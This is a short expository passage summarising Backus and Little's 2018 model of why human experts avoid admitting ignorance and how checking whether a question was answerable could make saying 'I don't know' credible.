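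Experts have even more reason to avoid saying "I don't know", because their reputation depends on seeming to know. Matthew Backus and Andrew Little analyse this problem in *I Don't Know* (2018). In their model, some questions have no answer that anyone could find, and only good experts can tell which. Admitting ignorance makes an expert look incompetent, whereas a guess may turn out to be right. Backus and Little find that checking later whether the expert's prediction came true often doesn't solve the problem, because a bad expert still does better by guessing. They propose checking whether the question was answerable. If it was not, a good expert would have said "I don't know", so saying it no longer looks like a sign of incompetence and a bad expert can say it too.
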